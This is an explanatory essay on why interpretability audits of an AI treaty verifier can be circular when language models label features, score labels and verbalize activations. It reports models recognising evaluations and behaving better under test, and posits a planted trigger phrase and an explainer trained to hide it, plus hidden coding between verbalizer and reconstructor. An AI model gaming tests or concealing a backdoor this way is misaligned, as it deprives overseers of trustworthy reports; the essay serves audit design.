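# Circularity in interpretability audits that rely on AI-generated explanations

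## What an interpretability audit is, and why an AI verifier would need one

An interpretability audit examines the numbers an AI model computes on the way to an answer, as well as the answer itself. Auditors use it to look for things the model's behaviour may not show, such as a hidden goal or an awareness of being tested. AI companies already do some of this. In its June 2026 assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic drew on interpretability analyses to conclude that the model was aware that certain reckless actions were transgressive while taking them.

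Verifying agreements between states is a harder use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that even rival powers may want to limit dangerous AI development, but neither will hold back if it cannot trust the other to do the same. Suppose two such states agree to cap their largest training runs and use an AI verifier, an AI system that reads each side's records and reports whether that side complies. One attraction is that software could read secret records and reveal only a verdict. Each state then needs grounds to believe that the verifier reports honestly about both sides. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to subvert verification, and the verifier is one obvious target.

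### Why behavioural tests fall short

The simplest way to gain confidence in a verifier is to test it on mock records. Testers plant violations in some of the records and count how many the verifier reports. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, says such testing rests on a silent assumption that behaviour under test conditions is a reliable proxy for behaviour in deployment.

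Models can break that assumption by recognising the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they have usually measured it by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This measure is becoming less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so the written reasoning alone would have suggested that awareness was declining.

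Recognizing a test can also change what a model does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recounts how Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked much better aligned than it was because it noticed the tests and picked the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the internal signal associated with being evaluated, the model behaved in misaligned ways roughly 8% of the time. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers.

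Evaluators have started to discount their own good results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a three-day assessment by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for strategic deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Given those rates and the short testing window, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

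Even if a model never noticed it was being tested, a second gap would remain, because a limited number of trials can't rule out rare failures. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to classical statistics, along with the consequence that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes very many trials. To show a failure rate below one in a million at this confidence level, testers need about three million trials without a failure.

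OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with Astra and found no action in its most serious category, behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. By the formula above, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 tasks. It could be even higher if the automated monitor would have missed such an action or if future tasks differ from the old ones. In a later revision of the card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

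*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using test sets of hundreds or thousands of queries to forecast failures in deployments that handle billions a day. The method estimates the probability pᵢ that query i produces the bad behaviour, which may be tiny but not zero, instead of only recording whether the query produced it once. The chance of at least one failure over n queries is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and the largest few pᵢ usually dominate it. The method fits a line to the ten most dangerous test queries and extrapolates. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

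That is an improvement, but it assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A state that had planted a trigger phrase in the verifier would choose one that no tester's distribution was likely to produce, so the test set would contain no evidence of the danger to extrapolate from.

### What is inside a language model

So the auditor has a reason to open the model up. For decades, as Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, recalls, the conventional wisdom was that this was impossible and that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. A single sentence is enough to show what researchers now look at:

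*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues this with "Mary". The model first splits the text into tokens (roughly, words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through 12 layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result to them. An activation is one of these lists as it stands at a given layer for a given piece of text. In GPT-2 small, it has 768 numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between word positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. By the last layer, the activation at the final "to" must contain the information that makes "Mary" the most likely next word.

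*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate values in the feed-forward network. A neuron fires when its value is positive. Usually no neuron fires only for "this name has already occurred". Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of many neurons.

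Suppose an activation had only two numbers but had to hold three concepts, with a repeated name stored as (1, 0), a shop as (0, 1) and a drink as (0.7, 0.7). The first number would rise for both repeated names and drinks, so it would be hard to interpret on its own. Each concept is still stored as a direction in the space of activations. A feature is such a direction, or sometimes a single neuron, that researchers treat as standing for one concept.

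To find the directions, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation x and computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, from which it tries to rebuild x. In a common form,

f = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Df + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ small. The squared term rewards an accurate copy of the activation, and the sum penalises the use of many features at once.

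The penalty makes the features readable, but it can also make them misleading. In the toy case, a text with a repeated name and a shop gives the activation (1, 1). Two features, each at strength 1, would rebuild it at a penalty of 2. The drink feature alone, at strength 1.43, also rebuilds it, at a penalty of only 1.43, so training favours the drink feature even if the text mentions no drink. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and exact overlaps like this are rarer. Still, rebuilding an activation accurately does not prove that the features are the concepts the model uses.

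Opinion on sparse autoencoders has changed over time. Anthropic reported in October 2023 that one had extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer model. Feldhus and Kopf cite later results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that read a single direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

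A circuit is a set of connected components, such as features and heads, that together carry out one task. The best-known example is the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence, which Wang and colleagues traced by hand in GPT-2 small. Roughly, some attention heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Other heads carry that information to the final "to" and turn attention away from John. Heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy "Mary" towards the output. The full diagram, which Feldhus and Kopf reproduce, also includes backup name movers and heads that make the right answer less likely.

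An auditor of an AI verifier would care about whether its activations contain a direction for "this is a test". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such a direction in six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one of each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences between the activations. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction separated benchmark prompts from ordinary user prompts in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. (AUROC is the chance that the projection ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested.

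This may not be an internal signal that behaviour conceals, because the labels came from the source of each prompt. A benchmark question counted as a test even if the model took it for an ordinary request. To label each prompt by what the model recognised, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes and two other families of methods. None consistently beat chance. The sign is also an imperfect label. Without special instructions, it appeared on 90.8% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on none from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It therefore mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam, which should have made it easier to predict.

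### Why language models do the reading

An autoencoder delivers directions without names. To name one by hand, a person reads the texts on which the feature is most active and works out what they share. GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of the model above, has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes each, one person would need about 13 working years for them. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, notes that researchers have extracted millions of features from production models, and every million adds another 42 years at the same pace. Language models can read quickly and cheaply, so researchers gave the work to them. They now do four jobs in an audit:

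- They label features. A language model that writes descriptions of another model's insides is an explainer. GPT-4 labelled all the neurons of GPT-2 XL in this way. Given texts that activate one feature in the Mary-and-John circuit, an explainer might write "a name that has already appeared".
- They describe activations. An activation verbalizer is an explainer that takes the activation itself as input. One design, the Activation Oracle, is a further-trained copy of the audited model that answers questions about an activation which researchers insert into its first layer. One could give it the activation at the final "to" and ask which name comes next. It was among the methods that failed to find the section sign.
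- They investigate. An auditing agent forms a hypothesis, chooses tools and runs the experiments. It might swap "John" for "Peter" and watch which heads respond. Barez proposes an agent that also selects and applies corrections to the model, though this is a research agenda and not a finished system.
- They grade. Heidari and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to decide whether an answer showed awareness of a test, so their figure of 93.9% is itself a language model's judgement. A grader can equally score an explanation or a whole audit report.

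The two states wanted to look inside the verifier because they could not trust what it said. If another model explains the verifier's internals to them, they have to trust that model instead. A clean report is then only as reliable as the explainer, which they may have no independent reason to trust.

An explainer can simply be mistaken. Feldhus and Kopf report that language models' descriptions are often too broad and vary with the prompt and the choice of model. These descriptions also tend to be more plausible than explanations from other methods, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful, meaning true of what the internal state does. A misleading explainer is a different danger because its output is selectively inaccurate, in a way that protects something.

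Suppose one of the states has planted a code phrase that makes the AI verifier report compliance whatever the records contain, and the feature that fires on this phrase also fires on repeated names. An explainer given only ordinary texts would label the feature "repeated names" by mistake, while an explainer trained to protect the code phrase would give the same label even when shown the phrase. Auditors can estimate the first explainer's error rate by rechecking a random sample of its labels, and they can improve it with more texts. Its errors would not be especially likely to affect that feature, whereas the second explainer could mislabel that feature and be right about every other one. If the verifier has a million features and the auditors recheck a thousand at random, they have a one in a thousand chance of drawing the false label.

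## How language models label features and how the labels are scored

An auditor with a million unnamed features needs labels for them and a way to tell which labels to believe. The usual method for both comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023). GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, then used the labels to predict the neurons' activations. Each label's score compares these predictions with the activations that researchers measured inside GPT-2 XL. Although GPT-4 helped to produce both the labels and the scores, the method is less circular than it sounds because GPT-4 could not alter the measured activations.

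### Explain, simulate and score

The procedure treats one neuron at a time:

1. Researchers run the audited model on tens of thousands of text excerpts, record how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and keep the excerpts on which it fires most.
2. The explainer reads these excerpts together with the activations and writes a short label.
3. The simulator gets the label and some evaluation text, but not the real activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
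4. A program correlates the predictions with the real activations.

If aₜ is the real activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over the text, then

score = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²).

This is the Pearson correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

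A label can score well and still omit something important, as with the feature that fires on both repeated names and the planted code phrase. Suppose the phrase is the single word "herons", and an excerpt that has already mentioned John ends with "and then John saw herons". The feature's real activations on these five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 6). The explainer has labelled the feature "a name that has already appeared", so the simulator predicts (0, 0, 7, 0, 0). The averages are 2.8 and 1.4, and the score is 36.4 / √(60.8 × 39.2), or about 0.75. The label gets this score even though it covers only one of the two tokens that make the feature fire and leaves out "herons", the one the auditor needs.

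In longer text, the omission barely lowers the score. Suppose 1,000 tokens contain 20 repeated names, each with an activation of 8, and the code word once, with an activation of 6. A simulator that predicts 7 for every repeated name and 0 for every other token scores 0.99. If the code word never appears in the evaluation text, the score is 1.

Steps 1 and 4 are arithmetic on measured activations, while steps 2 and 3 depend on a language model's output. Step 4 checks the label against the neuron's activations, but only on the evaluation text and only through the simulator. This still constrains the explainer, because a plausible label scores poorly if the neuron fires on something else. A poor simulator will usually lower a good label's score, which is a fairly safe error.

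A label might help the simulator predict well but misinform people, if it works through a private association that a human reader would miss. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call this worry steganography in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. They report that Bills and colleagues tested for it by asking people which labels they preferred, and they chose those with higher scores. This is some evidence against private associations in GPT-4's labels, though nobody had trained GPT-4 to write false labels.

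OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly. It counted over 1,000 neurons, out of 307,200, whose labels scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10, even though the evaluation text deliberately included the excerpts where neurons fired most strongly. Larger explainers wrote somewhat better labels, but GPT-4's were still worse than people's. Scores also fell sharply as the audited model grew, which is a problem for auditing frontier models.

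Polysemanticity is one reason for low scores, so Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better fitted the simulator's predictions, and repeated. The average score in layer 10 rose to 0.718. Because this procedure changes the direction to fit its explanation, the higher score shows that GPT-4 can describe the direction but gives no evidence that GPT-2 XL uses it.

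OpenAI also pointed out that even a high-scoring label describes only when a neuron fires. A neuron that fires on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activations perfectly in both cases, but an auditor usually wants to know what the model does as a result of the firing.

### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder's feature fires in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so a label mainly needs to indicate whether the feature fires at all.

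In detection, a language model reads the label and five excerpts and picks out the excerpts in which the feature fires. In fuzzing, the excerpts have some tokens marked, sometimes deliberately the wrong ones, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that make the feature fire. For both scores, a program compares the language model's answers with the measured activations.

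The two tests catch different mistakes. Detection would give the label "a name that has already appeared" full credit for the excerpt about John and the herons, since the repeated name is enough to identify it. Fuzzing would mark both "John" and "herons", and a careful scorer would reject "herons". A label that names the right token but omits the necessary context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

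| Step | What a language model decides | What a program measures or calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting excerpts | Nothing | Activations on every token, and their ranking |
| Labelling | The wording of the label | Nothing |
| Simulation | A predicted activation for each token | The correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Whether the feature fires in an excerpt | Whether it did, and how often the answers were right |
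| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens make the feature fire | Whether they did, and how often the answers were right |

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. EleutherAI, the research group where several of them work, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. Labelling every feature in a verifier is therefore affordable.

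The scores that take less compute also agree reasonably well with human judgment. Human raters judged how well 81 labels fitted 700 excerpts, and the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, a smaller scoring model gives the same labels lower scores, so a score depends partly on the model used.

A score also depends on which texts the researchers use. When they gave the explainer only the excerpts where a feature fired most strongly, it wrote precise labels that failed on weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activations sometimes led to labels too broad to be informative. Rare features are a worse problem. Paulo and colleagues ran an autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer, built for the model Gemma 2 9B, on a sample of ten million tokens. On average, 15% of the features never fired, and 30% fired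 no more than 200 times. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired. A planted code phrase is the kind of text that neither sample would contain, and the explainer has no excerpts to work from when a feature never fires.

### Errors behind a high score

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) independently tested OpenAI's best labels, using a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label describes and on nothing else, and checked both parts of the claim.

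The researchers looked for cases where the neuron should have fired but did not by having GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each in a sentence. They looked for cases where it fired but should not have by searching a large corpus for tokens that activated it and having GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. This test also used a language model, but the researchers checked the material by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and dropped the bad or ambiguous ones.

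On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that its label described (the precision), and the label described only 50% of the strings on which the neuron fired (the recall). One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Pairing the labels with random neurons gave a score of 0.00, so GPT-4's labels did contain information about their neurons.

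Among these 300 labels, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. The correlation is probably weak partly because all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations shrink when one of the quantities barely varies. Even so, an auditor could not have used the score to pick out the reliable labels among these top-scoring ones.

Huang and colleagues use a small calculation to explain how a label can score high and still be badly wrong. OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, five with the strongest firing and five chosen at random. A neuron that fires only on "2000" might be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The score can reveal the error only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share q of the corpus's excerpts contain it, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or about 5q when q is small. If q is one in a thousand, the error would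 go unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

OpenAI meant a score of 0.8 to show only that the label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. Part of the gap between 0.8 and 0.56 may come from weak activations that OpenAI never claimed to explain. But weak activations can also matter. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest activations in image models accounted for a very small share of a neuron's effect on the output, and that the inputs that caused weaker activations were often very different from those that caused the strongest.

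Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect the model's answers. Take the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they have when the prompt contains 2000 should make the model answer 2001. The researchers tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and compared several ways of choosing the neurons. Swapping neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the relevant concept changed the answer about as often as swapping neurons chosen at random, except on tasks with numbers, where it changed the answer somewhat more often.

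Neurons chosen by correlation, because they were active on the relevant words and quiet on others, had far stronger effects than those chosen using GPT-4's labels. In the first layer, the top 20% of the correlated neurons accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. GPT-4's labels mostly failed to identify the important neurons on this test. No single neuron tested could change the model's behaviour by itself, which suggests that much of the problem was using individual neurons as the unit of analysis.

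Vague wording makes labels harder to score. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Many have the form "X, specifically Y", where Y is a narrower case of X, and it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on the rest of X. Paulo and colleagues illustrate fuzzing with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In their example, the correct answer also accepts a mark on "running backs", a different position. A stricter reader would have rejected that mark, lowering the label's score.

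### Good scores for untrained networks

Since 2023, researchers have largely moved from labeling neurons to labeling the features of sparse autoencoders. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for these features score significantly higher than labels for neurons. High scores don't show that the features are concepts a model has learned, because features from networks that have learned nothing can get similar scores (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*).

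One experiment used the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers made copies of the models and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They also used versions of the models from before any training. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

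In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped across the layers, and only the control scored near chance. In the smallest models the random networks scored lower, and Heap and colleagues note earlier work on one-layer language models and on chess in which trained and random networks were easy to tell apart. The failure isn't universal, but it gets worse with model size, and a verifier would be large.

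The labels for the random networks could still be true. A random network gives each word a consistent pattern of numbers, and an autoencoder can pick that pattern out. The resulting features tended to fire on one word or a few words. If a feature fires on "Tuesday" and its label is "the word Tuesday", the label is true and deserves its high score, but the score can't show that the network computes anything involving Tuesdays.

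Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random networks by measuring how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random networks. This measurement does not rely on a language model to label or score features, and the difference had not shown up in the language model's scores.

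Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In some versions, they froze the feature directions at random values or let them change only slightly during training. In another, they randomly set and froze the part that determines when each feature fires. On Gemma 2 2B, labels for the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

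This result is a little less damning than it looks, because the autoencoder that came closest to normal scores could still learn a good deal. Its constraint, the loosest one, let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. That allows a learned component of 0.6, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.02.

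Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying for an audit. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so that they could check how many an autoencoder found. When some features were common and others rare, as in real text, three of the four designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. The best design recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If real autoencoders behave the same way, they may never learn a separate direction for a rare code phrase, and then even an honest explainer could not label that feature.

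### Simulators that do not need the explanation

A simulator is useful only if its predictions depend on the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a setting where the predictions mostly did not depend on it. They studied explanations of classifiers, which sort texts into categories, such as biographies by occupation or film reviews by sentiment. The simulator reads an explanation of how the classifier works and predicts the classifier's answers on new texts. More accurate predictions are supposed to indicate a better explanation.

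The researchers also ran the simulator with only a description of the task and the names of the categories, without an explanation or examples. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They had chosen the test texts so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct category would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, the simulator had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes with no information about the classifier.

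Explanations added little to what the simulator could do by itself. For one set of biographies, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both scored 0.712. The gains were clearest where categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, because the simulator could not solve the task by itself.

Hiding the category names behind labels such as Class 0 and Class 1 fails if the explanation reveals the names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately empty explanation, which gave the name of the predicted class as the reason for the prediction. With the names visible, this says only that the classifier answered "surgeon" because of "surgeon", but with the names hidden, it tells the simulator that Class 0 means surgeon, so the simulator can solve the task as before. This baseline beat every real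 concept-based method. The simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not use step-by-step reasoning. Larger ones might use explanations better, but they might also be better at solving the task without them.

Feature labels are less exposed to the first of these problems. The name of a category tells a simulator what to predict, but a simulator without a label has no information about which of 100,000 features to imitate. Huang and colleagues' random pairings had an F1 of zero, which also shows that an arbitrary label isn't enough. Even without a label, though, a simulator may be able to guess that a feature is more likely to fire on a marked "herons" than on a marked "the". Next to every score it relies on, an audit should therefore report the simulator's scores with no label and with another feature's label.

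The second problem applies more directly to neuron labels. The empty explanation did best because it supplied what the test required, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works. Similarly, the label "full stops" can let the simulator predict every activation of the neuron that might be counting sentences without showing the auditor what the neuron is for.

The simulator gave many of the same wrong answers as the classifier, although it had no information about the classifier. Presumably both had learned similar associations from similar text. Some of these answers may also have been marked wrong because of errors in the datasets' answer keys. Agreement between two models therefore does not prove that one captures how the other works.

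### Better scores and controls

The scores are still useful because they check the explainer's labels against measured activations on whatever text the auditors test. This check doesn't depend on trusting the explainer. In the noise control of Heap and colleagues, scores fell to chance, as they should have. A low score is a good reason to distrust a feature's label, or to suspect that the feature has no simple description. But a high average score doesn't prove that the labels describe what the model does.

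Most of the repairs take little extra work. Auditors can run the whole procedure on a copy of the verifier with random weights and report how far the real scores exceed the random ones. They can make the same comparison with the deliberately weakened autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues offer for this purpose. They can also test a label on examples built to break it, as Huang and colleagues did, instead of relying on random text to contain a counterexample. Finally, they can score labels by changing a feature and observing the output. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, a score of this kind separated a trained autoencoder from a random one.

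*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, also from EleutherAI, adapts the existing scores to measure a feature's interpretability without using a written label, and compares the results with human judgements. Leaving out the explainer removes one AI judgement from the evaluation of an autoencoder, but an auditor who wants to know what a particular feature stands for still needs a description.

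People could also do the scoring. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026), a study of neurons in image models, planned on three crowd workers per item and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per label. The expected error in the correlation was still 20–25%, and judging text would probably take longer than judging pictures. But at that price a million labels would cost about $2.2 million, a small fraction of the billions a state might spend on subverting verification. Human raters would remove the simulator's judgement from the score, but they would not catch the false label on the code-phrase feature unless "herons" was among the 180 inputs they saw.

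## Models trained to describe activations in words

A feature label has to fit every text on which the feature fires, but auditors often have a narrower question, such as what the AI verifier's activation contains when the verifier finishes reading one suspicious record and is about to report compliance. To answer this from labels, they would have to look up every active feature and combine many short phrases, some of them wrong. An activation verbalizer can describe that one activation directly in a few sentences.

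These sentences are easier to read than a list of labels but harder to score. A simulator can turn a label into numbers that a program can check, but a sentence like "the model suspects that this record is forged" doesn't give such definite predictions.

### Activation oracles

Activation oracles, the verbalizers that answer questions, have to train on questions with known answers. To create such questions, researchers can record a model's activations while it follows an instruction, such as to bring quantum mechanics into a conversation. The oracle learns to answer questions about the activations, and the instruction supplies the right answers. Researchers can then ask the oracle things they don't already know, such as whether the model believes it is being tested.

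In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles at Anthropic and were wary of the results. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it made up a reason involving memorable brand names. The oracles' narrow training data probably made both problems worse.

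A question can also reveal the answer the auditor expects. If auditors ask whether the verifier recognised a forged record, an oracle can answer yes because the question makes that plausible, without using the activation. Training also needs known answers, so it can't easily cover the states auditors most want to ask about, such as a hidden intention to protect one side.

### Natural language autoencoders

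The main proposal of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no questions or known answers. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but represents an activation as a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths. One language model turns the activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much information about the original. Chalnev independently developed a closely related design.

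Both models start as copies of the audited model. The verbalizer is a full copy. Researchers rescale the activation h and insert it into a fixed prompt, in the place where the model would normally have the vector for a word, and the verbalizer writes a description z of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z, but neither h nor the original text, and a learned linear step turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of h. Training makes the average squared error small:

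L = E‖h − AR(AV(h))‖².

Here AV(h) is the verbalizer's description, AR is the reconstructor, and E is the average over many activations and sampled descriptions. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs that Anthropic evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

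The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because the usual gradient can't pass through its sampled text. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

The loss does not require z to be true, or even to be English. z is in English because of an earlier stage of training. In that stage, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and described what a language model would be thinking about there. The researchers recorded the audited model's activation at the same point, then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries are guesses about the audited model. The researchers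 acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

During the reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this starting point. In its standard form it is

β · E[log AV(z | h) − log AV₀(z | h)],

where AV₀ is the verbalizer as it stood after learning from the summaries and β sets the strength. If training makes some garbled string 10,000 times likelier than it was under AV₀, that string costs 9.2β. The danger is real. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went on rising.

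NLAs have revealed things that nobody would have thought to ask an oracle about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt contained any plausible hint of Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the idea without relying on the verbalizer.

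The method requires a lot of computation because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. An AI verifier might read far more than that, so auditors would have to describe only a sample of the tokens and could easily miss the one that matters.

Averaging neighbouring activations would let one description cover a longer stretch of text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on the open model Qwen3-8B with stretches of up to 256 tokens. When the model had made up a fact, averaging made the descriptions more likely to reveal that it was made up, until the stretch grew longer than the made-up passage. But when they audited models trained to keep a secret word, the descriptions revealed the word mostly at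 one position, and averaging made them less likely to reveal it. A planted code word such as "herons" might behave like the secret word, since it occupies a single token.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from each description and compare them with the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Haiku 4.5 sometimes misjudged claims, so the results are approximate.

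The verbalizers made false claims at a substantial rate, and that rate stayed roughly flat through training, so a rising FVE does not show that the descriptions are becoming more accurate. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, and most false claims were at least related to the text's subject. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes. This works for someone looking for an idea to follow up, but a security agreement may depend on details such as whether a record lists 900 chips or 9,000.

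The researchers also found that true claims recurred more often than false ones across the descriptions of ten neighbouring tokens. This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions and would repeat a systematic error too.

One way to check a single claim is to delete it from the description and see whether the reconstructor rebuilds the activation less accurately, as it should if the claim reflects the activation. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier.

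The researchers also tested for hidden coding. Since the two models train together, the verbalizer could learn to use an innocent-looking phrase as a signal that only the reconstructor can decode. The researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, then gave the results to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes real information.

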